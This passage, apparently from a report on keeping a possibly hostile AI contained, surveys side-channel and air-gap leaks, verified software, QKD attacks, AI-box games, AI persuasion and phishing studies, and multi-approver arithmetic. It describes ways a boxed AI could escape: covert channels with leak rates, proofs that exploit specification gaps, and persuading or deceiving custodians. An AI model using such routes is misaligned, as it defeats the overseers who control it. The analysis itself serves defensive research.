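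Alfonseca and colleagues used the busy beaver problem as an illustration, and it has since become evidence about what undecidability means in practice. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a fixed number of internal states. The busy beaver problem is to find the longest time a machine with n states can run, starting from a blank tape, if it eventually stops. No procedure gives the answer for every n. In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues wrote that the answer was known only for fewer than five states, with about 40 five-state machines still unresolved.

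*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that the longest run of any five-state machine that stops takes 47,176,870 steps. A specialist had predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove this. The proof, which a computer has checked, lists 181,385,789 machines and determines whether each one stops. The team had no method that worked for every machine, so they wrote programs that each handled a large family of machines, and proved the remaining 13 individually.

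The result supports CSER, since particular cases of an undecidable problem were solved one at a time. But the cases soon get hard, and the behaviour of some six-state machines already seems to depend on deep unsolved problems in mathematics. If the standard axioms of mathematics are consistent, they cannot settle the answer for 748 states. An AI system is vastly larger than any of these machines. However, nobody designed the five-state machines to be easy to analyse, and engineers can design a program that way if they are willing to keep it simple.

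### Judging the barrier instead of the AI

A safeguard can be simple enough to verify even if the AI it contains is not. No procedure can predict, for every program, whether it will stop, but a timer that cuts the power after an hour stops any program, and its designer only has to understand the timer. Similarly, an engineer could prove that a small gate between an AI and the outside lets through at most 16 bits a day. The proof would cover every possible sequence of signals arriving at the gate, including any a superintelligence might choose.

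Alfonseca and colleagues' definition of containment excludes barriers like this, because it requires a control procedure to block a program if it would do harm and allow it otherwise. A gate that sometimes blocks harmless messages fails the second requirement, even though it may be perfectly safe. They conclude that some error is unavoidable in judging whether a machine is harmful, but designers can choose which error to make. A gate that passes only messages proved acceptable can err only by blocking too much. In the extreme case, it blocks everything and makes the AI useless.

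Any proof about a gate also depends on how engineers describe the gate. A proof about its software does not cover its power cable, and researchers have measured signals crossing barriers by routes the designers had not considered. Lampson's difficulty remains, because nobody can show that the list of channels is complete. Even a perfect gate could check only the number of bits or whether they fit some exact rule, not what they would lead a reader to do.

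## Laboratory tests of leaking devices and verified software

A real gate between an AI and the outside world draws power, gives off heat and takes time to respond, and an attacker can measure all of these.

*Cybersecurity of Quantum Key Distribution Implementations* (Alfassi, Gelles and colleagues, 2025) gives the toy example of a website that checks a password one character at a time, so that its response time shows how many characters were right. The same fault would badly weaken a four-digit door lock. A burglar who learns only whether each guess is right needs about 5,000 guesses on average to find one of the 10,000 possible codes. If the lock takes slightly longer for each correct digit, the burglar can work out the digits one by one in at most 40 guesses.

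### What power, timing and radio signals reveal

The cryptographer Paul Kocher introduced the study of side channels in 1996. *A Survey on Air-Gap Attacks* (Park, Yoo and colleagues, 2023) lists the signals from which researchers have since recovered keys, including the time an encryption takes, the power the chip draws, its electromagnetic emissions and the sound it makes.

A longer key helps little against such leaks. An AES-128 key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, but the chip handles it as 16 bytes. If the signals let an attacker test guesses for each byte separately, there are only 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses to try. Doubling the key to 256 bits raises this only to 8,192.

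Noise is a bigger obstacle. Attackers average many measurements, which reduces random noise by a factor of the square root of their number. A signal ten times weaker therefore takes 100 times as many measurements. According to *Interpreting Emergent Features in Deep Learning-based Side-channel Analysis* (2025), a direct attack on a real-world device may need millions of measurements.

Neural networks are good at finding faint patterns in noisy signals, and they have sharply reduced the number of measurements needed to recover a key. In *Machine Learning-Based AES Key Recovery via Side-Channel Analysis on the ASCAD Dataset* (2025), a neural network identified one byte of an AES key from about 65 publicly available electromagnetic measurements of a simple 8-bit chip running the cipher.

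*Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (Mothukuri and Parizi, 2026) reviews several attacks on leaking devices. One team recovered a full 128-bit AES key from a single power measurement of an implementation protected against such attacks. Another trained a model on one device and used it to attack others running the same algorithm, with about a tenth as many measurements as an older statistical method needs. Under laboratory conditions, researchers used consumer hardware to extract keys from electromagnetic signals 25 metres away. A 2025 paper reported a single-measurement attack on key generation in Kyber, the scheme that became ML-KEM, so moving to post-quantum cryptography does not eliminate these attacks.

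These counts exclude the measurements needed for training. The attacker must first collect these with known keys, often tens of thousands of them and usually from a similar device. That is a serious obstacle if the target is one of a kind, but a minor one if anyone can buy the same kind of device.

Single-measurement attacks also weaken the defence of changing keys often. If an attacker needs a million measurements and the device replaces its key after a thousand uses, the attack fails. The one-time pad is the extreme case, because the device uses each key bit only once and the attacker has no repeated uses to average. But an attacker with a clear enough signal doesn't need to average, as engineers discovered during the Second World War with a machine that encrypted messages using one-time tape.

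### Splitting the secret inside the chip

Masking is the main defence against side channels within a chip. To mask a bit, the chip draws a random bit, combines the two with exclusive-or, and processes the random bit and the result separately, as two shares. A 1 becomes either 0 and 1 or 1 and 0, with equal probability, so neither share alone reveals anything about the original bit. This is secret sharing on a very small scale, and one sensor may pick up a little of every share, which is the weakness that the theorems on leaking shares describe.

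In 1999, Suresh Chari and colleagues at IBM proved that the number of measurements an attacker needs grows exponentially with the number of shares, provided the signal from each share is noisy enough. If each extra share multiplied the number of measurements by 100, going from two shares to five would multiply it by a million. The noise condition is the weak point, because some of the noise comes from the attacker's own instruments and a better instrument removes it. Mothukuri and Parizi also cite deep-learning attacks that defeated a masking scheme designed to resist power analysis.

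Masking an entire calculation takes many resources, so designers may choose to mask only part of it. *Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking in Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Hardware* (2026) examines how much this weakens security. It measures the attacker's position by multiplying the signal-to-noise ratio by the number of measurements. The attack recovered the full key in 30 percent of trials when this product was 500, in 17 of 20 trials at 1,500, and in every trial at 3,000. If the signal has a hundredth of the power of the noise, a product of 3,000 corresponds to 300,000 measurements.

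Extra computation could not make up for too few measurements in these trials. In a separate run with 1,500 measurements, the attack failed six times out of 20, each time with half of the key's 256 numbers wrong. A further search of up to about a million guesses did not recover the key in any of those six cases. Collecting more measurements did work, so partial masking delays but does not stop an attacker who has continued access to the device.

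### Signals across an air gap

The leaks described so far are accidental. A program on an isolated computer can also send signals deliberately, by varying how the machine works so that its light, heat, sound or radio emissions change. These are covert channels of the kind Lampson worried about. *Talking to the Airgap* (2025) says research on using them to get data out goes back more than 25 years.

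The table gives published distances and data rates. The figures for memory chips come from *RAMBO* (2024), those for magnetic fields from *ODINI* (2018), and those for the hard-drive light and sound in general from *LED-it-GO* (2017). The rest come from Park and colleagues. The last two columns show how long a 128-bit key and a one-terabyte AI model would take to transmit at those rates, ignoring errors.

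| Signal | Distance | Bits per second | 128-bit key | One terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-drive light | Line of sight | 4,000 | 0.03 seconds | 63 years |
| Radio from memory chips | 3 m | 1,000 | 0.13 seconds | 250 years |
| Radio from memory chips | 7 m | 100 | 1.3 seconds | 2,500 years |
| Sound | About 15 m | Under 100 | Over 1.3 seconds | Over 2,500 years |
| Power-supply noise | 5 m | 50 | 2.6 seconds | 5,100 years |
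| Mains power line | Length of the line | 10 | 13 seconds | 25,000 years |
| Magnetic field | 1 m | 1 | 2 minutes | 250,000 years |
| Fan vibration | Depends on the surface | 0.5 | 4 minutes | 510,000 years |
| Heat | 40 cm | 0.002 | 16 hours | 114 million years |

Even the fastest of these channels would take decades to leak a large model from a building unless someone made it much faster, but all of them could leak a key within a day.

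Nearly all of this research assumes that the attacker has already compromised the machine. Park and colleagues assume that malicious software got in through a supplier or a deceived employee, as has happened in real cases, and that nothing interferes with the signal. The attacker also needs a receiver within range. In practice, they write, users, obstacles and background noise slow transmission well below the published rates, and sending data could take from minutes to several days. An AI confined to an isolated machine would already be running there, so it would not need to break in, but it would still need something outside to receive the signal.

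The newest channels have similar limits. *SPECTER* (2026) describes signaling by controlling the power to USB devices. This method works only if both the computer and the attached device support the necessary controls, and it may trigger notifications or interrupt the device, which an alert defender could notice. *Talking to the Airgap* reports a channel in the opposite direction, in which radio commands reach isolated devices that contain no radio. This method also assumes that the attacker's code is already running on the device.

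Distance is an effective defence. In the *RAMBO* tests, the signal-to-noise ratio fell by a factor of 1,000 between half a metre and seven metres. Shielding works better against some signals than others. A Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, lets low-frequency magnetic fields through, although they weaken quickly with distance. *ODINI* reached 10 or 40 bits per second only within about 20 centimetres of the computer. A shielded room with a wide empty zone around it would therefore stop most of the channels in the table, but the power line would need separate protection because it leads out of the room.

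### Quantum key distribution as a test case

Quantum key distribution (QKD) lets two parties create a secret key by sending particles of light (photons). Its security proofs hold even against an adversary with unlimited computing power. Companies sell devices based on it, and researchers have spent decades attacking them, which makes QKD the fullest example of how a product can fall short of such a proof.

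Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard published the best-known protocol, BB84, in 1984. It works as follows:

1. Alice sends a series of photons. For each one she picks a random bit and a random setting, upright or diagonal, which determine the direction in which the photon's light vibrates.
2. Bob measures each photon in a setting that he picks at random. If it matches Alice's, he reads her bit. If it doesn't, he gets a random result.
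3. They announce their settings publicly and keep only the bits for which the settings matched, about half.
4. They compare a random sample of those bits, and stop if too many differ.
5. Otherwise they correct any remaining errors and compress the unpublished bits into a shorter key, which removes nearly everything Eve could have learned.

Suppose Eve measures every photon and sends Bob a replacement. She picks the wrong setting half the time, and Bob then gets a random result, which is wrong half the time. So a quarter of the bits Alice and Bob keep will disagree. If they compare 100 of them, the chance of seeing no errors is 0.75¹⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10 trillion. Faster computers don't help Eve, because she has to choose her measurement before Alice announces the setting. The full proofs cover every other attack that quantum mechanics allows.

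Strangers normally cannot agree on a secret key while an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power listens. Quantum key distribution (QKD) partly avoids this limit because the eavesdropper, Eve, cannot copy a photon without disturbing it. Alice and Bob must still know that they are communicating with each other and not with Eve, so the protocol assumes an authenticated channel. Wegman and Carter's authentication tags can provide one using a short shared key. QKD can therefore turn a short shared key into a long one, but it cannot produce the first key.

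BB84's basic security proof assumes that Alice sends one photon at a time. Real transmitters sometimes sent two in the same state, and Eve, the eavesdropper, could keep one and measure it after Alice announced her setting. According to Alfassi and colleagues, this flaw made every QKD experiment until about 2000 insecure. Designers later countered it by randomly varying the brightness of the pulses, which exposes Eve if she treats two-photon pulses differently from single photons.

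Bob's equipment had a worse problem. In 2010, Lars Lydersen and colleagues showed that Eve could use bright light to control what the detectors in two commercial systems registered. She could then obtain the whole key without causing the errors that are supposed to reveal her. The proof had assumed that the detectors respond to single photons, which these did not do under bright light.

Alfassi and colleagues argue that a tester with minimal knowledge of the device could have found this attack. An attacker may therefore not need the blueprints either. They propose "quantum fuzzing", in which testers send a device unusual inputs and watch for unexpected behaviour, as software testers already do. Designers could catch more flaws this way before selling a product.

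#### Keys from devices that nobody trusts

Device-independent QKD aims to give a secure key even if Eve built the devices. *Device-Independent Quantum Key Distribution* (2025) surveys this method as a response to attacks like the bright-light attack. The method relies on a game similar to the grid puzzle with two separated provers.

Alice and Bob each feed a random bit into their own device, and each device returns a bit. The devices win if their answers differ when both inputs are 1 and match for any other inputs. Devices that follow a plan made in advance can win at most 75 percent of rounds, which they can do by always answering 0. Devices that share entangled particles can win at most about 85 percent. A score near that maximum proves that nobody else can predict the answers, because particles so strongly linked to each other cannot also be linked to anything an eavesdropper has. Alice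 and Bob can then make a key from the answers without knowing how the devices work.

In a 2022 experiment, researchers at the University of Oxford and elsewhere produced about 96,000 bits of key this way in eight hours, using two trapped ions about two metres apart. The proof still requires that the inputs are random and that the devices do not transmit their answers to Eve, so the key would not be secure if a device contained a hidden radio. Device independence removes the need to model the detectors, but users must still trust that the room leaks nothing.

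#### Why the security agencies advise against it

The NSA's *Quantum key distribution and quantum key cryptography* (2020), guidance previously kept within government, advises against using quantum key distribution (QKD) in national security systems unless several limitations are overcome. Ivezic (2026), in *NSA Still Says No to QKD, With a New Certification Case*, reports that the agency maintained this position in October 2026 and added that the security of a certified system can weaken once it is in use.

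Britain's National Cyber Security Centre will not support quantum key distribution (QKD) for government or military use. Its *Quantum networking technologies*, published in August 2025, accepts that QKD is provably secure, but only "given a model of operation". It objects that QKD cannot authenticate anybody and that combining quantum and ordinary equipment makes systems more complex. It also says that building devices that resist well-resourced attackers is an ongoing challenge.

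Both agencies have judged the devices as much as the theory. Technopolis' *Quantum key distribution research report* (2026), an independent study for the British government, found that organisations used QKD only in research, testbeds and pilots. Most of the 38 people interviewed saw the gap between real systems and the proof as a sign of immaturity rather than a fundamental flaw. However, 25 of them were academics or QKD suppliers, who may tend to be optimistic.

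The NCSC prefers post-quantum cryptography, which offers only computational security. This preference makes sense against an attacker with a quantum computer, but less against one who might solve the underlying mathematical problems. The NCSC's alternative is to combine QKD with pre-shared authentication keys, which it considers hard to manage at scale. Two sites that can exchange such keys by hand could also exchange one-time pads. A courier can carry a terabyte of key on one drive, and a QKD link producing a million bits per second would take 93 days to deliver as much. The case for QKD is stronger where couriers cannot travel often.

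### What a proof about software covers

Many security failures come from programming mistakes, which are easier to rule out than physical leaks. In formal verification, engineers state exactly what a program should do and prove mathematically that it does so, with a computer checking every step of the proof.

The best-known example of verified software is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of memory. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia completed a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code match their specification. The proof rules out buffer overflows, a common flaw in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, among many other flaws. During the proof, the team found 144 defects that earlier testing had missed. Later proofs covered the compiled code and showed that a correctly configured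 seL4 stops one program from reading or changing another's data without permission.

All of these proofs assume that the processor carries out each instruction as documented, and they leave out how long anything takes.

In January 2018, researchers disclosed two groups of processor flaws, Spectre and Meltdown. To save time, modern processors predict which instructions will come next and start them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its cache, a small store of recently used data, and affect how long later operations take. On many common processors, a program could use these timing differences to recover data it had no permission to read, which disproved the assumption that discarded work leaves no observable trace.

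seL4's model of the processor contained neither the guessing nor the timing, so the flaws did not contradict a single line of the proof. A system running seL4 on an affected processor could leak all the same. Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's designers, and colleagues have since developed ways to divide or clear the shared parts of a processor when it switches between programs. These depend on hardware that lets software reset every such part, which many processors do not.

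Formal verification has remained rare because it takes so much labor. The original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years, including the development of tools, or more than two person-years per thousand lines of code. AI systems can now write long machine-checked proofs in mathematics much faster than people can, and they should reduce the labor of software proofs too. A small program checks each step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote it.

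The savings will be smaller for the rest of the work. A famous theorem already has an agreed statement, whereas people must decide what a secure kernel is supposed to do and write it down correctly. They must also decide which hardware features to model. A hostile AI that wrote both a program and its proof could exploit a gap in the specification or the hardware model. For example, if the specification did not mention timing, a program that leaked secrets through timing could still have a valid proof.

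### What human attackers can show about a stronger one

If people can carry out an attack, a stronger attacker with the same access can too. If 65 measurements were enough for a neural network in 2025, they would be enough for a superintelligence. But failed attacks don't establish a limit on what a stronger attacker could do. If a laboratory tries one attack on 300 devices and it never works, the laboratory can be about 95 percent confident that the same attack would succeed on fewer than one device in a hundred, but it has learned nothing about attacks that nobody has thought of.

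If engineers know how much a device leaks, they can use information theory to calculate the most an attacker could learn from the leak. Suppose each use of a random 128-bit key reveals at most 0.001 bits about it, with independent noise each time. An attacker then needs at least 128,000 uses to learn the whole key from the leak alone, however cleverly it analyses the measurements. The 0.001 figure is hard to establish because tests can show only that a device leaks at least a certain amount, and someone with a better sensor may find more.

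*ODINI* shows how a channel's capacity could limit a stronger attacker. It calculates a capacity of 30 to 300 bits per second for its magnetic channel, depending on distance, while its actual transmissions reached 1 to 40. Better encoding alone could therefore make the channel perhaps ten or thirty times faster, but no attacker, however intelligent, could exceed that capacity with the same signal and sensor. A more sensitive sensor would raise the capacity.

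Defenders can count how many times a device uses a key and then destroy the key, and they can measure the distance to the nearest place where a stranger could put a receiver. They have less control over how much information the device leaks in each use, because that depends partly on instruments that nobody has built yet.

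## Experiments on persuading the people who hold the keys

Every threshold scheme depends on the people who hold its shares. An attacker who cannot solve the mathematics or pick up a signal from the device can still try to talk three of the five holders into using their shares. The evidence on how well that would work is indirect and comes from informal games between volunteers, experiments on opinions and donations, and tests in which organisations send fake scam emails to their own staff.

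### The AI-box games

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argued with people who wanted to run such an AI on sealed hardware, with only a text channel to its programmers. He thought the AI would persuade somebody to release it, while they thought they could always refuse. To test this, he offered to play the AI in a private chat of at least two hours and pay the other player, the gatekeeper, if he failed to get out.

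Eliezer Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20, and both let him out. In a later post, *Shut up and do the impossible*, he recalls that people then began offering him stakes of thousands of dollars. He played three more games, won the first, lost the next two and then stopped.

After the second game he wrote down rules. The AI player may not offer real rewards or make real threats. The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly, so a trick doesn't count. The gatekeeper must keep talking until time is up and must decide alone. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think it over, the AI player can declare that the week has passed. Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree.

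Other people have repeated the game with mixed results. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports two wins by Tuxedage, one as the gatekeeper against Fjoelsvider and one as the AI against SoundLogic. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* reports a loss for the gatekeeper. In *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, the AI player lost to an anonymous gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting.

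Yudkowsky made the secrecy rule because he thought people who read a transcript would tell themselves that they would have resisted. But the rule also prevents anyone from checking why a gatekeeper gave in. Some may have been persuaded by an argument that a real AI could use. Others may have decided that a win for the AI would teach the public a useful lesson, a reason that would apply only in a game. Gatekeepers who win also seem more willing to release transcripts, so outsiders know least about the most important games, the ones the AI won.

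The players were also self-selected. Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who advocated AI boxes and said they could not imagine being persuaded. These people may have been hard to persuade, but they were also interested enough in AI to spend an evening on the game, and in the first two games they stood to gain no more than $20 by refusing. Even if his five opponents had been a random sample, three wins in five would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

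Still, a few people who were confident they would refuse did release the AI, so confidence is no guarantee. The rules also removed protections that a real custodian could have. One reader of the frustrated player's post said that, faced with a real AI in a box, they would think over its arguments for a night and consult other smart people, which the game forbids.

### Champion debaters against AI

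Controlled experiments avoid the secrecy and most of the self-selection, though they measure something milder. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments by the UK AI Security Institute and several universities, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

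| Human persuaders | Number | Points by which they moved opinion | Extra points for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. The best individual among the debaters and members of the public moved opinion by an estimated 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI.

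The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were true. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making false claims.

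A narrow channel therefore offers some protection against persuasion as well as theft. But slowing these models down would still leave them as persuasive as a very good debater, who could do considerable harm. A more capable AI might also need fewer words to persuade someone.

The fourth experiment measured an action, donating to charity. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Some first talked to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, and others first talked to an AI. The canvassers raised 7 pence more per person than a control group gave, and the AI raised 21 pence more.

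These effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A new donation offer after about four and a half months showed no effect from either the AI or the human persuaders. An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect remained after one month.

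The fading of persuasion over months matters a great deal to a political campaign, but less to a thief, who needs a custodian to act only once, perhaps within the hour. A rule that custodians must wait a week before approving anything would help mainly by giving them time to check what they had heard. The effect of the persuasion would probably not wear off much in that week, given how much remained after a month.

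### Whether anybody has to listen

The participants in those experiments had agreed to a conversation, but *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion on people who hadn't. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

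Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those shifts equal 1 and 21 percentage points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots cannot force people into an open conversation.

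Real campaigns provide similar evidence. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, describes a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections that used AI chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7 percent replied, and 10 to 20 percent of those kept talking for an hour or more (about two or three of every thousand voters texted). Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, likewise argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it.

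This is less reassuring for custodians than for voters. A voter can ignore a text message, but a custodian who reads an AI's reports and decides on its requests has to pay attention, as Yudkowsky's gatekeepers did. An AI in the same office could also bring up access at any time, whereas the covert chatbot had to wait for its topic to come up. The people who can release something should therefore have no contact with an AI that might want it released, and other people should talk to that AI instead.

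Warning custodians that an AI will try to persuade them may help less than one would hope. *Just the Facts* (2026) studied AI conversations that reduce belief in conspiracy theories and found that such a warning did not detectably weaken the effect. The AI became much less persuasive only when the researchers stopped it from using evidence and counterarguments. However, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a brief lesson about AI gives some protection. Custodians' training should probably include more than a warning, although neither study tested people who had a rule to uphold.

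### Phishing tests on trained staff

Phishing tests come closer to the custodian's position because the targets have instructions to refuse. A phishing message impersonates a trusted sender to get the recipient to click a link or hand over a password. In spear phishing, the attacker tailors the message to the recipient.

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent test emails to 7,741 addresses at a university. A week before the emails began, everybody received a briefing with training materials and an instruction to delete suspicious messages. About 4 percent clicked on generic phishing emails, whether a person or an AI had written them. The click rate for personalised emails was 10.0 percent when an AI wrote them and 24.2 percent when people did, although the second figure comes from only 99 delivered messages.

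The AI-written emails cost about three cents each. The team used fairly simple models that ran on its own computers, so 10 percent is probably a low estimate for current AI. BIFOLD, one of the research institutes involved in the trial, writes in *AI Goes Phishing* that it expects higher rates from stronger models.

In a smaller test, AI already matched human experts at writing phishing emails. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) divided 101 participants into four groups. The click rate was 12 percent for ordinary control emails, 54 percent for personalised emails written by human experts, 54 percent for those written by an AI, and 56 percent for those written by an AI with human help. With only about 25 people in each group, the last three figures are indistinguishable. The gap between 54 percent here and 10 percent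 at the university shows how much these rates depend on who the targets are and how researchers run the test.

A click is only the first step of a phishing attack. *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing* (Townsend, 2026) describes an argument, from an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks, that organisations should also measure how many people give away their passwords and how many report the message. Reports matter especially under threshold control, because one custodian who recognises an attack can warn the others.

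Criminals don't need AI to trick people into giving up access. Whittaker (2026), in *How a phone call allowed a hacker to steal millions of people's personal data*, describes how someone phoned a customer support agent at the Dutch telecoms company Odido earlier that year and captured the agent's login details through a fake web page. The hacker stole personal information about more than six million people.

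### From a changed opinion to a broken rule

Most participants in the persuasion experiments had no reason to keep their first answer and lost nothing by changing it. A custodian has a duty to refuse, may lose a job by giving in, and knows the right answer to an improper request before the conversation starts, so he or she doesn't have to win the argument. Another reader of the frustrated AI player's post suggested answering every offer by saying that it might well be true but the AI was staying in the box. The reader compared this to being bored for two hours.

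An average shift of 13 points on an opinion scale does not mean that 13 percent of people would do something forbidden. Suppose a custodian's willingness to release a key starts at 2 out of 100, and they would act only above 50. A 13-point shift would bring them only to 15. But averages hide large differences between people. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to people, depending on the group.

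The donations are better evidence because they were real acts, but giving away part of an unexpected pound is easy and most people approve of it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizeable effects on behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues point to earlier work in which effects on attitudes and actions were uncorrelated, and conversations packed with information were worse at producing political action. The opinion results therefore don't show how often an AI could get somebody to act, let alone to break a rule.

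All of this concerns a custodian who knows that the request is improper. The phishing results suggest that it is easier to make an improper request look proper. Custodians can't refuse everything, because their job includes approving genuine requests, and resolving to follow the rules doesn't protect a custodian who sincerely believes that the rules allow this one. Simon similarly distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them. Deception looks like the greater danger for a custodian, and the large persuasion experiments were not designed to measure it.

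Those experiments also put strangers together for 15 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages within an existing relationship can be unusually persuasive. They were writing about human persuaders, but staff might place the same trust in an AI they had relied on for a year.

### When five approvers fail together

Organisations usually deal with fallible people by asking several of them. Suppose that an action needs three of five approvers, and that an attacker's story has a 10 percent chance of deceiving each of them, independently of the others. This is also the click rate for AI-written spear phishing at the university, though approving an action should take more than a click. There are ten ways to choose which three approvers fail and five ways to choose four, so the chance that at least three fail is

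10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086,

or 0.86 percent. Asking five people has made the attacker's task almost twelve times harder.

The benefit of requiring three of five approvers to agree depends on each one usually being right. If the story deceives each approver 54 percent of the time, the click rate that Heiding and colleagues found, it deceives at least three of them 57 percent of the time, which is slightly worse than relying on a single approver. If it deceives each approver 90 percent of the time, it deceives at least three 99 percent of the time and all five 59 percent of the time. Shared approval therefore gives little protection against an adversary that can deceive nearly anyone.

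Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success. An attacker with a 0.86 percent chance per attempt would have a 58 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 separate attempts, if nobody raised the alarm.

The weakest assumption is independence. Suppose there is also a 5 percent chance of one deception that fools all five approvers at once, such as a false report on a screen that they all use. In the other 95 percent of cases, the earlier calculation still applies:

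0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086 ≈ 0.058.

The total risk rises from 0.86 percent to about 5.8 percent, and nearly all of it comes from the shared deception, which is a common-cause failure. In 2025, for instance, several approvers at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit signed the same disguised transaction.

Extra approvals hardly help against a common cause. Separate information does. Suppose that the five approvers stop sharing one source and each use a different one, and that each source independently has a 5 percent chance of being false. Each approver is no harder to deceive than before, with a total risk of 14.5 percent in both cases, but they now seldom fail together:

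| Approvals needed out of five | Independent deceptions only | With one shared source, false 5% of the time | With five separate sources, each false 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.86% | 5.8% | 2.4% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 5.0% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.0% | 0.006% |

In the same example, with three approvals and a shared source, making the shared deception less likely reduces risk more than training each person. Training that halves each person's own error rate from 10 to 5 percent reduces the total risk from 5.8 to 5.1 percent, while halving the chance of the shared deception reduces it to 3.3 percent. The 5 percent chance of a shared deception is invented, and the experiments described here can't be used to estimate it because they tested people one at a time.

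Choosing approvers of different ages or political views is probably not enough. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI significantly outperformed human persuaders in 45 of 49 groups of participants, defined by demographic, political and psychological differences. Its lead was somewhat smaller among participants who already knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points against 7.0. Approvers' knowledge and how they get it therefore seem to matter more than who they are. One approver could read the original logs, another could telephone the person who made the request on a number already on file, and a third could repeat the calculation on a different machine. An attacker would then have to prepare several consistent deceptions.

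It is harder to decide whether the approvers should talk to each other. Yudkowsky suggested a version of his game in which the AI can speak secretly to any member of a committee, and the member can report the conversation to the rest, truthfully or not. An honest report could expose the attack. But an approver whom the AI has convinced may be more persuasive than the AI, because they are sincere and their colleagues trust them. A sensible compromise is for each approver to check the request and record a decision alone, and then for all of them to compare reasons before anybody acts.

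## Field cases of one-time keys and shared control

For decades, governments and companies have used one-time keys and shared approval to protect secrets, money and weapons. Their opponents, unlike volunteers in an experiment, could choose any method and spend years on it. Several of these systems failed even though their mathematics was sound.

### Soviet pads with duplicate pages

During the Second World War, Soviet clerks encrypted cables from diplomats, trade officials and spies by replacing the words with numbers from a codebook, then adding random digits from a one-time pad. If the clerks had used each page of the pad for only one cable, the cables would have stayed secret forever, even from someone who had stolen the codebook.

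American army analysts studied copies of these cables in a project now known as Venona. *Venona* (Hatch, 2022) describes how they noticed statistical anomalies that a true one-time pad would not produce. The Soviets had used some pages twice, probably under wartime pressure as German armies approached Moscow, and had distributed the duplicates so cleverly that their own users could not tell. A clerk could use a page once and burn it, but the message could still be exposed if a clerk in another office used an identical page. Users therefore relied on whoever made and distributed the pads to ensure that no key was reused, and they could not check this themselves.

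When two cables used the same key page, the analysts could cancel out the random digits, but they still had to reconstruct the codebook. Finding the pairs was also a large task, since 10,000 cables form about 50 million possible pairs. Computing power and insight both speed up these tasks. According to RealClearHistory's *Venona's Revelation of Soviet Spy Ring* (2019), the Americans read nothing before the war ended, decrypted their first message in 1946 and closed the project in 1980.

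The wartime analysts had about 750,000 intercepted cables, a little under half of them from Soviet intelligence organisations. The CIA's *Venona* (1996) reports that some 2,900 intelligence messages were released to the public, or less than one percent of the intelligence traffic. A superintelligence might recover more from the cables that shared key pages, but it could do no better than the analysts with a cable whose key page was random and used only once.

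Even this small fraction did the Soviets serious damage. *VENONA An Overview* credits the project with stopping numerous spies, who were arrested or forced to flee, and notes that the analysts worked without supercomputers or captured pads. Moscow learned about the work from its own agents, including the British intelligence officer Kim Philby, but it could not take back cables that the Americans had already copied.

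### A one-time tape in a machine that leaked

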